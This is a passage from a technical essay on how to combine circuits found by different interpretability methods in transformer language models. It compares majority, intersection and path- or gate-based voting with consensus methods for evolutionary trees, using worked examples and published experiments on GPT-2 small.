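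Ranking edges within each layer discards differences in score size between layers. Suppose three edges in layer 2 score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and three in layer 9 score 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. This ranking turns both sets into 1, 0.5 and 0, so the edge that scored 0.03 now outranks the one that scored 0.5. Training can correct this but averaging can't, so ranking across the whole graph is better for combining runs.

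The way a method scales its scores can cause a similar problem. Information flow routes, a method that compares activations without altering any, gives each node's incoming edges scores that add up to 1, however little the node matters, so an edge into an unimportant node can outscore an edge into an important one. To compare this method with others, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* rescales the other methods' scores in the same way, then builds the circuit by searching rather than by taking the highest scores.

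Ranking removes differences in units, but not errors in the scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that EAP-IG's scoring formula can put edges in the wrong order even when their effects simply add up. The formula multiplies an edge's total change by its average slope, as if the activation changed at a steady rate. In an invented example, one activation stays near 0 for most of the blend between the two inputs, then jumps to 1. The output rises with a slope of 3 until the activation reaches 0.1, then stays flat. The true effect is 0.3, but nearly all the sampled slopes are 3, so the score is close to 3. An edge with a steady slope of 1 and a true effect of 1 scores 1, so it ranks lower despite its larger effect. Their alternative, CEAP, corrects the order by weighting each slope by how much the activation changes at that step.

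Ranking by absolute value also discards the sign, which shows whether an edge supports the behaviour or works against it. Without signs, two runs appear to agree on an edge even if it helps in one and hurts in the other. The researcher should store the sign separately and check which convention each study uses. In the EAP formula given earlier, a positive score means that altering the edge raises the loss, so the edge helps. Méloux and colleagues subtract the normal result from the patched one, so if the measure is the logit difference, a helpful edge gets a negative score. Averaging the two sets of scores without reversing the signs of one set would cancel out the edges on which they agree.

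Learned masks have no signs, because their values lie between 0 and 1. To recover signs, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* either copies the sign of the EAP-IG score that the mask started from or calculates how a measure of the circuit's performance would change if the mask opened slightly further. After tuning, the paper uses the calculated signs for GPT-2 small and the copied ones for both Qwen-2.5 tasks. Copied signs are adequate for building a circuit, but they don't independently confirm EAP-IG's signs.

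### Edges that a run could not have reported

The absence of a component or edge from a circuit is evidence against it only if the run could have found it. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the absence of an attention head is not evidence against that head. ACC++, the method that Franco and colleagues used to trace a circuit for each prompt, follows only paths through attention, so its circuits likewise provide no evidence against the MLPs they leave out. A circuit built from the highest signed scores is likely to omit edges that work against the behaviour, even if the method scored them correctly.

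The altered input can also prevent patching from detecting some edges. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, the normal and altered texts differ only in the last five of 21 tokens. Later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so patching with these texts cannot reveal what the model does at the first 16 positions.

If two of four methods examine only attention, a simple vote count gives an MLP edge only two votes out of four, even when both of the methods that examine MLP blocks find it. The record for each run should therefore distinguish between edges found, edges tested but not found, and edges the method could not test.

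Other limits depend on the mechanism itself, and nobody knows in advance where they apply. For example, noising fails to detect interchangeable edges. The researcher can at least record the direction of patching for each run and whether the method tests edges one at a time or together.

### Runs that are nearly the same

Running one method five times with trivial changes would give the method and any systematic error in it five votes. To prevent this, the researcher needs to group near-duplicate runs.

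A method's name doesn't reliably show which of these groups it belongs to. Méloux and colleagues tried seven variants of EAP and related methods on IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Two versions of EAP-IG returned the same six edges, although they averaged scores differently and used different replacement activations. A third version, which averages the gradients at the normal and altered inputs, returned nine edges, only one of which was among those six.

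Low overlap doesn't make two runs independent, however. Methods that use similar gradients can miss the same edges even when the edges they choose differ. One run may also build on another, as when Edge Pruning starts from EAP-IG's scores. It therefore helps to list what the runs share, such as the scoring formula, the direction of patching, the prompts and the starting values, and then measure the overlap. If two runs share most of these and overlap as much as repeated runs of one method, they belong in one group.

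Repeated runs with different random seeds also belong in one group, even if their edges vary. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports that the size and faithfulness of its circuits hardly depend on the mask's random starting values. The edges are less stable. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For 500-edge IOI circuits from Edge Pruning, pairs found by noising differed on about 45 more edges than pairs found by combining noising with denoising. This gap was about 15 edges for ACDC and 2 for EAP.

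The researcher can keep one run from each group of duplicates or count the group as one vote. It is best to keep every run in the table and label its group, because rules for combining circuits differ in how they treat duplicates.

### A worked example

We can compare the rules on a small example where the right answer is known. The true circuit, taken from Chen and colleagues, has four inputs, A1 to A4. Node B1 is active only if both A1 and A2 are. Node B2 is active if at least one of A3 and A4 is. The output C is the sum of B1 and B2. If every active node has the value 1, C is 2 on the normal input, where all four inputs are active, and 0 on the altered input, where none are. The circuit has six edges. The graph also contains a fifth input, A5, whose edge to C does not affect the behaviour.

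The five runs are invented, but their results for the true edges follow Chen and colleagues' analysis. With noising, all three methods find both edges into B1. ACDC and Edge Pruning each find only one of the two edges into B2, and EAP finds neither. The search order determines which edge ACDC keeps, and the mask's starting values determine which one Edge Pruning keeps. With denoising, EAP finds both edges into B2 and neither edge into B1.

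Two of the runs use EAP with noising, one measuring the logit difference and the other the probability difference. Suppose both include the false edge from A5 because the gradient on the normal input is misleading. The denoising run uses the gradient on the altered input and does not include this edge.

| Run | A1-B1 | A2-B1 | A3-B2 | A4-B2 | B1-C | B2-C | A5-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
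| ACDC, noising | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EAP, noising, logit difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EAP, noising, probability difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge Pruning, noising | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EAP, denoising | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Votes out of five** | **4** | **4** | **2** | **2** | **5** | **5** | **2** |

All five runs use the same graph. Four have five edges, and the denoising run has four. Adding a fifth to match the others would mean including an edge with a score of zero.

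The table shows the edges before dead ends are removed. In both noising runs of EAP, B2 has an edge to C but no incoming edges, so removing dead ends would delete B2-C from those circuits. It would delete B1-C from the denoising run's circuit for the same reason. B2-C would then have three votes and B1-C four, instead of five each, even though every method had detected both edges.

The two noising runs of EAP produced identical circuits (Jaccard index 1), so they belong in one group. The denoising run of EAP produced a circuit that shares only two edges with the noising circuit, out of seven across both, for an index of 0.29. ACDC's circuit is much closer to the noising circuit, with an index of 0.67.

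The false edge, A5-C, has two votes, the same number as each of the true edges into B2. Both of its votes come from the duplicate runs, whereas A3-B2 and A4-B2 each have one vote from a noising run and one from the denoising run.

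## What consensus methods guarantee for evolutionary trees, and what carries over to circuits

Edward Adams published the first rule for combining conflicting evolutionary trees in 1972. Bryant (2003) surveys the many that followed in *A Classification of Consensus Methods for Phylogenetics*, and notes that most came from an interest in combinatorial properties rather than from criteria for inferring evolutionary history. The guarantees are therefore mathematical, and some don't hold for circuits.

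### Trees as sets of clades

A clade is an ancestor with all its descendants. Here only the living species matter, so we can treat a clade as a set of living species. Suppose A and B are each other's closest relatives, C is the next closest, then D, then E. The clades of this tree are AB, ABC and ABCD. Single species and the full set appear in every tree, so we don't list them. The list of clades determines the tree.

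Not every list of clades forms a tree. For example, ABC and BCD cannot both be clades, because B has only one line of ancestors. The common ancestor of each clade would lie on that line, so the clade with the older ancestor would contain the other. Two clades therefore fit together only if one contains the other or they have no species in common. If every two clades on a list fit together, the whole list forms exactly one tree. This is a theorem of Buneman's, which *Refinement-stable Consensus Methods* (Fischer and Hendriksen, 2021) restates for this purpose.

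### Four rules applied to three trees

The table lists the clades of three invented trees for five species, and the clades that four consensus methods keep.

| Clade | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Strict | Majority | Greedy | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | yes | no |
| AB | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no | AB or AC | no |
| AC | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no | AB or AC | no |
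| BCD | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no | no | no |
| BD | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no | no | no |
| BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no | yes |

Strict consensus keeps the clades found in every tree, here only ABCD. Majority rule, which Margush and McMorris introduced in 1981, keeps those found in more than half of the trees, so it also keeps ABC.

Greedy consensus goes through the clades from the most common to the least, and keeps each one that fits with those already kept. After keeping ABCD and ABC, it rejects BCD and BD, which conflict with ABC. AB and AC each appear in one tree and fit with ABC but not with each other, so the greedy tree contains whichever comes first. Bryant points out that in PHYLIP, a standard program, the order of the trees in the input file can decide such a tie.

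Adams consensus compares how the trees divide the species, starting from the root, and keeps two species together only if every tree does. All three trees first separate E from ABCD. Trees 1 and 2 then separate D from ABC, while tree 3 separates A from BCD. Only B and C stay together in all three, so the Adams tree contains the clade BC, which is in none of the original trees.

The group BC means that in every tree, the latest common ancestor of B and C is more recent than that of all four species A to D. Adams proved that the method preserves every relationship of this kind that all the trees share. BC does not have the usual meaning, that B and C are each other's closest relatives. All three trees rule that out, since B is closer to A in tree 1, C is closer to A in tree 2, and B is closer to D in tree 3.

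### Why majority clades always fit together

Clades that pass the majority rule never conflict. Suppose clades X and Y each appear in more than k/2 of k trees. Their appearances total more than k, so at least one tree contains both, and clades of the same tree are always compatible. This holds for any two majority clades, so by Buneman's theorem all of them together form one tree. A threshold of exactly half would not guarantee this, because with four trees, one clade could appear in the first two and a conflicting clade in the other two.

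The majority tree also has the fewest total differences from the original trees, if each clade found in one tree but not the other counts as one difference. *Algorithms for the Majority Rule (+) Consensus Tree* (2013) cites a related justification, that the majority tree is the best one to report if every wrong clade and every missing clade adds a fixed penalty.

Fischer and Hendriksen prove that if new data add clades to the original trees without removing any, the majority tree can gain clades but never lose them. But in *Can we 'future-proof' consensus trees?*, Bryant, Francis and Steel (2016) prove that no consensus method that meets three basic conditions can always keep its earlier conclusions when new species are added to the trees. The method must return the common tree when all the trees are identical, and neither the order of the trees nor the names of the species may affect the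 result.

### Replacing clades with edges

No published work seems to have applied these rules to circuits, so the adaptation here is new and untested. It treats each run as a tree and each edge as a clade. The runs must use the same computation graph, just as the trees must cover the same species. (Supertree methods relax that requirement.)

Circuits differ from trees mainly in that edges never exclude one another. Any set of edges from the graph is a subgraph, so any vote over edges returns a subgraph, and no compatibility proof is needed. Several tree methods also become redundant. Greedy consensus would add every edge found in any circuit. Loose consensus keeps every clade that appears in at least one tree and that no tree contradicts. *Graph-based method for constructing consensus trees* (2025) defines the frequency difference method as keeping every clade that is more common than each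 clade that conflicts with it. Without conflicts, all three methods return the union of the circuits. Only the threshold rules remain distinct, from a single run (the union) through more than half of the runs (majority rule) to every run (the intersection).

Circuits can still disagree in three ways. One run may omit an edge that another includes, two runs may give the same edge opposite signs, or two runs may include the same component but assign it different roles, as in the conflict over the network that composes reorderings.

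Opposite signs do exclude each other, so the tree methods are useful again here. Suppose that of eight runs, three report that an edge helps the behaviour, one reports that it hurts, and four omit it. Neither sign has a majority, but the frequency difference method would keep the edge as helpful because more runs report that sign than its opposite. The same applies to roles if they exclude each other, but the matrix and subset accounts of that network turned out not to.

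The smallest-difference property carries over to circuits. If s of k runs contain an edge, keeping it creates k − s differences from the runs and dropping it creates s, so keeping it is better exactly when s is more than half of k. As with clades, adding edges to one run's circuit can add edges to the majority circuit but never remove them. Edge votes have an advantage over clade votes when the graph grows, because new components add new edges without changing the votes for old ones, provided that the runs still return the old edges.

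The loss-based justification carries over less well to circuits because it assumes that each missing edge does the same damage. If a behaviour depends on a chain of five edges, missing one may be as bad as missing all five.

### Two votes that go wrong

A subgraph is not necessarily a mechanism. Suppose a signal travels from the input to head P along edge x, from P to head Q along edge y, and from Q to the output along edge z. Three runs return the circuits {x, y}, {y, z} and {x, z}. Each edge appears in two of the three circuits, so the majority circuit is the complete path x-y-z, which none of the runs returned.

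The votes would be the same whether or not the complete path is real. If it is real and each run missed a different edge through noise, the vote has corrected all three circuits. But the edges might instead belong to different mechanisms. For example, P might receive the input on one kind of prompt and pass a signal to Q only on another, in which case the complete path never operates.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the same pattern in group decisions. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore wins by two votes to one, although all three employees reject the conclusion that they should give up the pay rise. List and Pettit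 call this the discursive dilemma. The group will buy the device if it votes on the premises, but not if it votes on the conclusion. In the circuit example, the edges are the premises and the complete path is the conclusion.

List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure that meets a few undemanding conditions can always avoid the dilemma. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2009) attributes majority voting's vulnerability to sets of three or more statements that are contradictory as a whole, although every smaller selection from them is consistent. Clades avoid this problem because any conflicting set of clades includes two that conflict with each other. Paths are vulnerable because "x is in the circuit", "y is in the circuit", "z is in the circuit" and "the complete path is not in the circuit" contradict one another only when all four are taken together.

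A higher threshold can restore the guarantee. If a path has n edges and each edge appears in more than (n − 1)/n of the runs, then at least one run contains the whole path. This is because each edge is missing from fewer than 1/n of the runs, so the runs missing at least one of the n edges cannot add up to all of them. For n = 2, this is the argument for majority clades. Each edge must appear in more than two thirds of the runs for a path of three edges, and in more than 90 percent for a path of ten, so for long paths the guarantee requires something close to the intersection.

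The opposite failure occurs when the model has three separate routes from the input to the output, any one of which is enough. Three runs each find a different route, and each circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Every edge has one vote out of three, so the majority circuit is empty. More runs don't help if each still finds one route at random, since each edge will appear in about a third of them.

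A majority vote over routes that partly overlap can leave disconnected fragments. Suppose there are two early heads, P1 and P2, and two later ones, Q1 and Q2. One run finds the route through P1 and Q1, another the route through P1 and Q2, and a third the route through P2 and Q2. The edges from the input to P1 and from Q2 to the output each get two votes, while every other edge, including the one from P1 to Q2, gets one. The majority circuit contains only those two edges, which don't connect, so removing dead ends would leave nothing.

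An equivalent of Adams consensus could record what such runs have in common. If head P influences head Q in every run, but through different intermediate components, the combined result could state that "P affects Q by some route". This statement would need the same caution as the clade BC, because drawing it as an ordinary edge from P to Q would imply a direct connection that no run had found.

### Voting on whole paths or gates

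Counting votes for whole paths prevents the first failure. A path wins if more than half of the runs contain all of its edges. In the example, no run contains x, y and z together, so the path has no votes. Any two winning paths must appear together in at least one run, by the argument used for clades. But with three or more winning paths, the combined circuit can again contain a route that joins pieces of each and appears in no run.

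Random omissions affect path votes more than edge votes. Suppose each run includes each true edge with 90 percent probability, independently of the others. A six-edge path will be complete in about 53 percent of runs, but a seven-edge path in only about 48 percent. With enough runs, an edge vote would almost certainly recover the seven-edge path, while a path vote would usually reject it.

There are also far too many paths to list. In the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small, a signal can bypass a layer's heads or enter any of the 12 through any of three inputs, which makes 37 options. It can then pass through or bypass the MLP block, for 74 options per layer. Over 12 layers, that gives about 2.7 × 10²² paths from input to output. Only paths that appear in some run need counting, but a circuit of a few hundred edges can still contain a great many.

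Counting votes for paths doesn't help with the three separate routes, because each still has only one vote. Counting votes for gates can help there. A gate is a node together with its inputs and the rule for combining them. In the worked example, A3 and A4 are alternative inputs to B2, and each of their edges has only two votes out of five. But three of the five runs contain at least one of the two edges, so the gate has a majority. B1 needs both of its inputs, so a run should count towards that gate only if it contains both edges, as four of the five runs do.

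The drawback is that the researcher must know the type of gate before counting, and Chen and colleagues' method for identifying it requires both noising and denoising runs. The result may also depend on the run that revealed the gate. Without the denoising run, only two of the remaining four runs show an input to B2, which is not a majority. A majority for "A3 or A4" also means less than a majority for an edge, because the runs that found only one input are not evidence that the other one works.

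### Merging conclusions or pooling data

In *Against Consensus*, Barrett, Donoghue and Sober (1991) reject consensus altogether and favour building one tree from all the pooled data. According to Bryant, they object that the strict consensus of two trees may not be the most parsimonious tree for the combined data, meaning the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes.

An invented example shows how this can happen. For one data set, tree X requires 10 changes, tree Y 11 and tree Z 15. For another, X requires 15, Y 11 and Z 10. Separate analyses select X for the first data set and Z for the second. Together, the data require 25 changes for X, 22 for Y and 25 for Z, so the pooled analysis selects Y. If X and Z share a clade that Y contradicts, strict consensus of X and Z keeps that clade, even though the tree selected from the pooled data contradicts it.

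The equivalent for circuits is to combine prompts or scores before selecting any edges. Suppose four runs use the same method on different samples of prompts, with a cut-off of 0.10. One edge scores 0.09 in every run, so it gets no votes. Another scores 0.11 in three runs and 0 in the fourth, so it gets three votes, but its average is only 0.083. Voting keeps the second edge and drops the first, while pooling the scores ranks the first higher.

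Bryant replies that the two approaches have different purposes. Someone who wants the most parsimonious tree should use a method designed to find it. Consensus shows where two data sets agree and conflict, which a single pooled tree hides. In Bryant's view, the trouble comes mostly from treating a consensus tree as a new inference about evolution instead of a summary. A consensus tree can support an inference if the trees it summarizes are independent, because independent trees are unlikely to share clades by chance. Agreement between circuits can also support an inference, if the methods that found them are independent enough not to share their mistakes.

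Levasseur and Lapointe (2001), in *War and Peace in Phylogenetics*, recommend both pooling the data sets to build one tree and combining the trees built from each data set, then comparing the results. They did this for 15 published studies with 2 to 8 data sets each. On average, strict consensus trees recovered 20 percent of the clades in the pooled trees, and majority trees recovered 52 percent. Average consensus, which averages the distances between species in the separate trees, recovered 78 percent. It gave the same tree as pooling in 4 of the 15 studies. In another 4, removing weakly supported clades from the pooled tree eliminated all the conflicts.

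Strict consensus never contradicted the pooled tree, but in three of the studies the strict consensus tree contained no clades, so it could not have contradicted anything. The higher figure for average consensus suggests that much of the apparent advantage of pooling comes from using distances, which ordinary consensus discards. Scores may play a similar role for circuits.

Pooling can mislead too. Degnan, Degiorgio and colleagues (2008) note in *Properties of Consensus Methods for Inferring Species Trees from Gene Trees* that joining genes into one data set assumes they all have the same tree. If they don't, the analysis may fit one history to a mixture of several. *Concatenation fails to describe the anomalous radiation of giant cockroaches* reports a real case in which pooling missed the best-supported species tree, and only a model that allowed the genes to have different trees recovered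 it. Similarly, when Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box prompts, they got one circuit that apparently merged two mechanisms.

Some biologists therefore pool data sets only if a statistical test finds no serious conflict between them. A researcher could likewise pool two groups of prompts only if the circuit from each is faithful on the other. Pooling across methods is harder because ACDC and EAP, for example, measure different effects, which a researcher cannot simply add up.

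### When the most common tree is wrong

Majorities have another weakness, even when every tree is correct. A gene's history can differ from the history of the species carrying it, because a species usually has several versions of a gene at once. If we trace copies of a gene from two species back in time, they may stay separate throughout the most recent population the species shared and meet only in an older one, possibly after one of them has joined a line from a third species.

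Degnan and Rosenberg (2006), in *Discordance of Species Trees with Their Most Likely Gene Trees*, show that the most common gene tree can be the wrong one. Suppose species D branched off first, then C, and then A and B separated, all within a short time. Traced back in time, the four species' copies of a gene will often reach the oldest population before any two have met at a common ancestor, and then join in random order. There are 18 possible sequences. Only one gives the tree that matches the species, in which A joins B, then C, then D. Two give the tree that pairs A with B and C with D, because either pair can form first. So in these cases the paired tree has a probability of 2/18 and the correct one 1/18. When the paired tree is more probable overall, adding genes makes it more likely that the wrong tree will be the most common in the sample.

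Degnan and Rosenberg prove that this can happen for every species tree with five or more species if some of its branches are short enough. It probably does not affect humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. For four species, the problem arises when both internal branches are shorter than about 0.156 units, on a scale that adjusts for population size, and the shorter internal branch for these apes is about 1.2 units long. *Gene flow and an anomaly zone complicate phylogenomic inference* reports a case in a family of birds that diversified rapidly. *Rooted triple consensus and anomalous gene trees* reports no sign of the problem in 216 animal genes and suggests that errors in the gene trees are a bigger concern.

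Voting on clades is safer than voting on whole trees. Degnan and colleagues prove that, with enough correct gene trees, the majority tree contains no false clades, though it may omit true ones. For three species, the probability that a gene tree matches the species tree is

1 − (2/3)e^(−T)

where T is the length of the internal branch. At T = 0.2, the correct tree has a probability of 45 percent and each of the two wrong trees 27 percent. The correct tree is the most common, but it has no majority, so majority rule keeps nothing however many genes there are.

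Greedy consensus fills such gaps, sometimes wrongly. In one of Degnan and colleagues' four-species examples, both internal branches have a length of 0.05, and the true clade AB appears in 27.5 percent of gene trees. The most common clade compatible with AB is the false clade CD, at 21.2 percent, so greedy consensus keeps both. Building the tree from the most common arrangement of each set of three species recovers the correct tree, given enough genes.

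These results depend on a model of how species trees produce gene trees, and circuits have no equivalent model. Nothing therefore ensures that correct edges will be more common than wrong ones, or that a majority circuit's only errors will be missing edges. Every run in a set can be wrong, as with the gate that has two interchangeable inputs. Noising runs of ACDC would never return both edges together, so even among a thousand runs, none would return the correct gate.

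## Keeping only what every method finds

The intersection keeps an edge only if every run reports it. For the five runs of the worked example, it keeps only B1-C and B2-C. It rejects the false edge from A5, but also all four edges that carry signals into B1 and B2. The two edges it keeps are therefore not connected to the input, and removing dead ends would remove them too.

The denoising run alone removes A1-B1 and A2-B1 from the intersection. The other four runs all find these edges, which complete the gate at B1. Denoising with EAP cannot detect either edge, yet this rule lets its omission override the other four runs. Counting only the runs that could have tested each edge would solve this only if the researcher knew in advance that the method could not detect them. Duplicate runs don't change the intersection, whereas ten identical circuits could decide a majority vote.

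### Each further run can only remove edges

Adding a run can only remove edges from the intersection. Suppose a behaviour uses 400 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, and each run includes each true edge with 95 percent probability and each other edge with 1 percent probability, all independently. One run then returns about 380 true edges and 321 false ones. The intersection of three runs has about 343 true edges and almost certainly no false ones. The intersection of 20 runs has only about 143 true edges, even though there were almost certainly no false ones left to remove after the third run. After the first few runs, the size of the intersection depends more on the number of runs than on the mechanism.

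Assuming that the runs make independent errors is optimistic, because an error that all the runs share remains no matter how many runs are added. If every run in the worked example had used EAP with noising, the false edge A5-C would have stayed.

In *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap*, Bach (2009) proves that intersection can recover the correct set of variables for the Lasso, a form of regression that selects a few variables from a larger set. With a suitable penalty, the probability that the Lasso selects every relevant variable approaches 1 exponentially fast as the data grow, while it selects irrelevant variables only some of the time. Intersecting the selections from several bootstrap samples therefore keeps the relevant variables and removes the irrelevant ones. The procedure in *Bolasso* (2008) ends by refitting the regression on only the remaining variables.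 The corresponding step for circuits is to test the intersection by itself, since it may be less faithful than the circuits that produced it.

Bach's condition requires important edges to be almost certain to appear, and circuit discovery often fails to meet it. For example, no edge appeared in all 330 of the Greater-Than circuits found by Méloux and colleagues.

Intersecting circuits from runs that differ only in their cut-off adds no information. A method's 200 highest-scoring edges are all among its 400 highest, so the intersection is just the 200-edge circuit. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) avoids this by pruning one graph with separate cut-offs for nodes and edges, tightening one while loosening the other. With nine such settings on Gemma-2-2B, the intersection matched one of the individual circuits on only 8 of 50 prompts. Parekh also reports that intersections were about 40 times smaller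 than the union, and that copying an intersection's activations from a prompt with a different answer moved the output 57 percent as far towards that answer as copying the whole union's activations. These last two results appear to come from three nested settings, where the intersection is just the smallest circuit. Because all the settings use the same scores, intersecting them can correct for an arbitrary cut-off but not for errors in the scores.

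Shrinkage also distorts comparisons between tasks. Li and Subramani found that RelP's component circuits for different tasks had an overlap of about 0.38 when a component had to appear in half of the examples, and hardly any when it had to appear in every example. The tasks were the same, but the stricter rule left circuits too small to share many components.

If the methods score each edge, the researcher can use a version of this rule that doesn't keep fewer edges as methods are added. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* experiments with giving each edge the lowest score it receives from any method. A fixed cut-off then gives the ordinary intersection, because the lowest score passes exactly when all the scores do. The researcher can instead keep a set number of edges, such as the 400 with the highest minimum scores, however many methods are used. The scores must be on a common scale.

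### Twenty circuits for the same task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows how small an intersection can become. Its main experiments apply DiscoGP, a learned-mask method, to GPT-2 small. They use zero ablation, so edges outside the circuit carry zeros instead of activations from an altered input. (The paper calls a circuit that can work alone under this condition a "sheaf.") On IOI, a circuit is correct if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores about 50 percent.

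DiscoGP trains its mask to perform the task, to keep few edges, and to make the task fail when the circuit is absent. To find circuits unlike the earlier ones, the researchers add a penalty for reusing edges:

overlap penalty = (λ / |E|) · Σ σ(l)

The sum runs over the edges in earlier circuits, and |E| is the number of edges in the graph. Each edge has an adjustable number l, which σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. The higher this value, the more likely the edge is to be kept. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term that limits the circuit's size has the same form but covers every edge, so training penalizes an edge from an earlier circuit twice and any other edge once. An edge from an earlier circuit can still stay if it improves performance enough to outweigh both penalties.

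With this penalty, the researchers found two IOI circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both score 100 percent. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either one, or 4.1 percent. The researchers call this close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9 percent. On eight other data sets, covering grammar and Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1 to 11.0 percent and scored at least 91 percent.

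The two IOI circuits differ mostly because the search used a penalty to find different circuits. Two circuits found by changing only the random seed overlapped by 18.5 percent. The search with the penalty shows that very different circuits exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary runs would find them.

The researchers then ran the search 20 times, with and without the penalty. The table gives the number of edges that all the circuits share and the number found in at least one.

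| Runs combined | Shared, no penalty | In any, no penalty | Shared, with penalty | In any, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 897 | 897 | 918 | 918 |
| 2 | 292 | 1,576 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 5 | 64 | 3,089 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 32 | 4,752 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 20 | 20 | 6,560 | 11 | 7,382 |

All 40 circuits score at least 98.8 percent. The researchers conclude that the runs do not converge on a common core. The pattern is similar in Pythia-160M, although the IOI circuits there average only about 80 percent accuracy.

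The numbers also fit a less drastic conclusion, that the circuits share a core that is very small but not due to chance. Three random circuits of average size would be expected to share less than one edge, yet 11 edges appear in all 20 circuits despite the penalty, and the last four runs removed none of them.

The removal test also suggests that the shared edges are important. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit reduces accuracy to 46 percent, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain, so the model can't use what is left of the second circuit as a replacement for the first. Either both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit's remaining edges.

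### The three-edge circuit

The researchers also tested the intersection on its own as a circuit. They kept only edges on a complete path from input to output, and counted the intersection as empty if no such path existed. The intersection still scored over 90 percent when reduced to 11 edges, while the rest of the model stayed near chance.

An exhaustive search within those 11 edges found three that score 86.7 percent on their own. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from the head to the output. Removing these three from the earlier circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3 percent. When the researchers excluded the three edges from the search, DiscoGP could not find an IOI circuit that scored above 80 percent. This is good evidence that intersection works as a filter, since it reduced 7,382 candidate edges to a handful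 that can do most of the task.

It is weaker evidence about how the model does the task. Head 10.7 is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found to work against the right name in the full model. The three-edge circuit may use this suppression to choose the right name. The head's query and key inputs carry only zeros, so it should attend equally to every word so far. If it suppresses the names it attends to, it suppresses "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once. The circuit would then choose correctly because "Mary" appears less often, even if the full model does the task differently.

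Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 or 99.9 percent. Removing any two lowers it to about 31 percent, the same as removing all three. A method that alters one edge at a time in the full model could therefore reject all three. These figures don't fit a single chain, because cutting a chain twice should do no more damage than cutting it once, so some of the edges presumably affect the answer by other routes too.

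The researchers also argue that the model doesn't need the core. IOI prompts come in two orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the right answer and B is the repeated name. When they searched for a circuit for each order separately and excluded the three edges, they found working circuits that used less than 3.5 percent of the graph's edges.

However, splitting the task may have made it easier, because the right answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and the second in BABA prompts. A circuit for one order could succeed by outputting the name in that position, without detecting which name is repeated. Testing each circuit on the other order would show whether it relies on position, because if it does, it would output the wrong name.

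The orders are still worth examining separately. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports systematically higher faithfulness scores for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts. Rai and colleagues found average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task. If the two orders use different mechanisms, intersecting their circuits removes the parts specific to either order.

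### Small changes to ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning

The other methods in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* did not use the overlap penalty, so their disagreements are more typical of those researchers see in practice. ACDC visits the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order, so the researchers varied that order while keeping the threshold fixed. When they ablated edges using activations from altered inputs, the circuits averaged 353 edges and shared 174, about half. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and shared 302, or 14 percent. The choice of ablation greatly affected the size of the intersection, so the zero-ablation result may overstate how many edges are lost in studies that use altered inputs.

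When the researchers changed only the names in the IOI prompts, which should not affect the mechanism, EAP still produced different circuits. The circuits overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges. EAP's circuits also performed relatively poorly on the task, so this instability is better evidence about the method than about the model.

Edge Pruning's results depended strongly on its training objective. With the usual objective, matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, IOI circuits averaged 499 edges and shared 226. With an objective that considers only the task's answers, they averaged 320 edges and shared 35. Accuracy was similar, at 97 and 99 percent. The researchers suggest that the usual objective makes the circuits look more consistent by retaining edges that the task does not need. But the usual objective is also stricter, so fewer circuits can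 meet it. Some of the variety among circuits probably comes from requiring only that the right name be more likely than the wrong one.

### The argument that alternatives must exist

The paper also offers a mathematical explanation for the variety. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to each of the model's output scores on a given prompt. A circuit's effect on each score is then the sum of its edges' amounts. Round these sums to the nearest multiple of a small number δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than possible rounded results, at least two circuits must have the same result, so their sums differ by at most δ in every score. If the circuits outnumber the results by a large enough factor, two of the matching circuits must also share few edges.

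The last step uses the model's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. If each of a circuit's scores differs from the full model's corresponding score by less than half this margin, the circuit gives the same answer as the model.

The proof requires strong assumptions. It leaves out the normalisation layers that rescale activations in a real transformer, and it treats the edges' effects as very nearly additive. More importantly, the counting argument shows only that two circuits match each other, and two circuits that are wrong in the same way would also match. It assumes, rather than proves, that both circuits are close to the full model.

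There may be too few circuits for the counting argument to work on realistic data. The simplified graph in the proof has one edge for each head and MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. A test with 100 prompts and two name scores per prompt produces 200 numbers. Even if each number could round to only two values, there would be 2^200 possible results, so the argument would not guarantee a match. It makes alternative circuits plausible in large graphs, but the evidence for them in GPT-2 comes from the experiments.

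### Backups and counterweights

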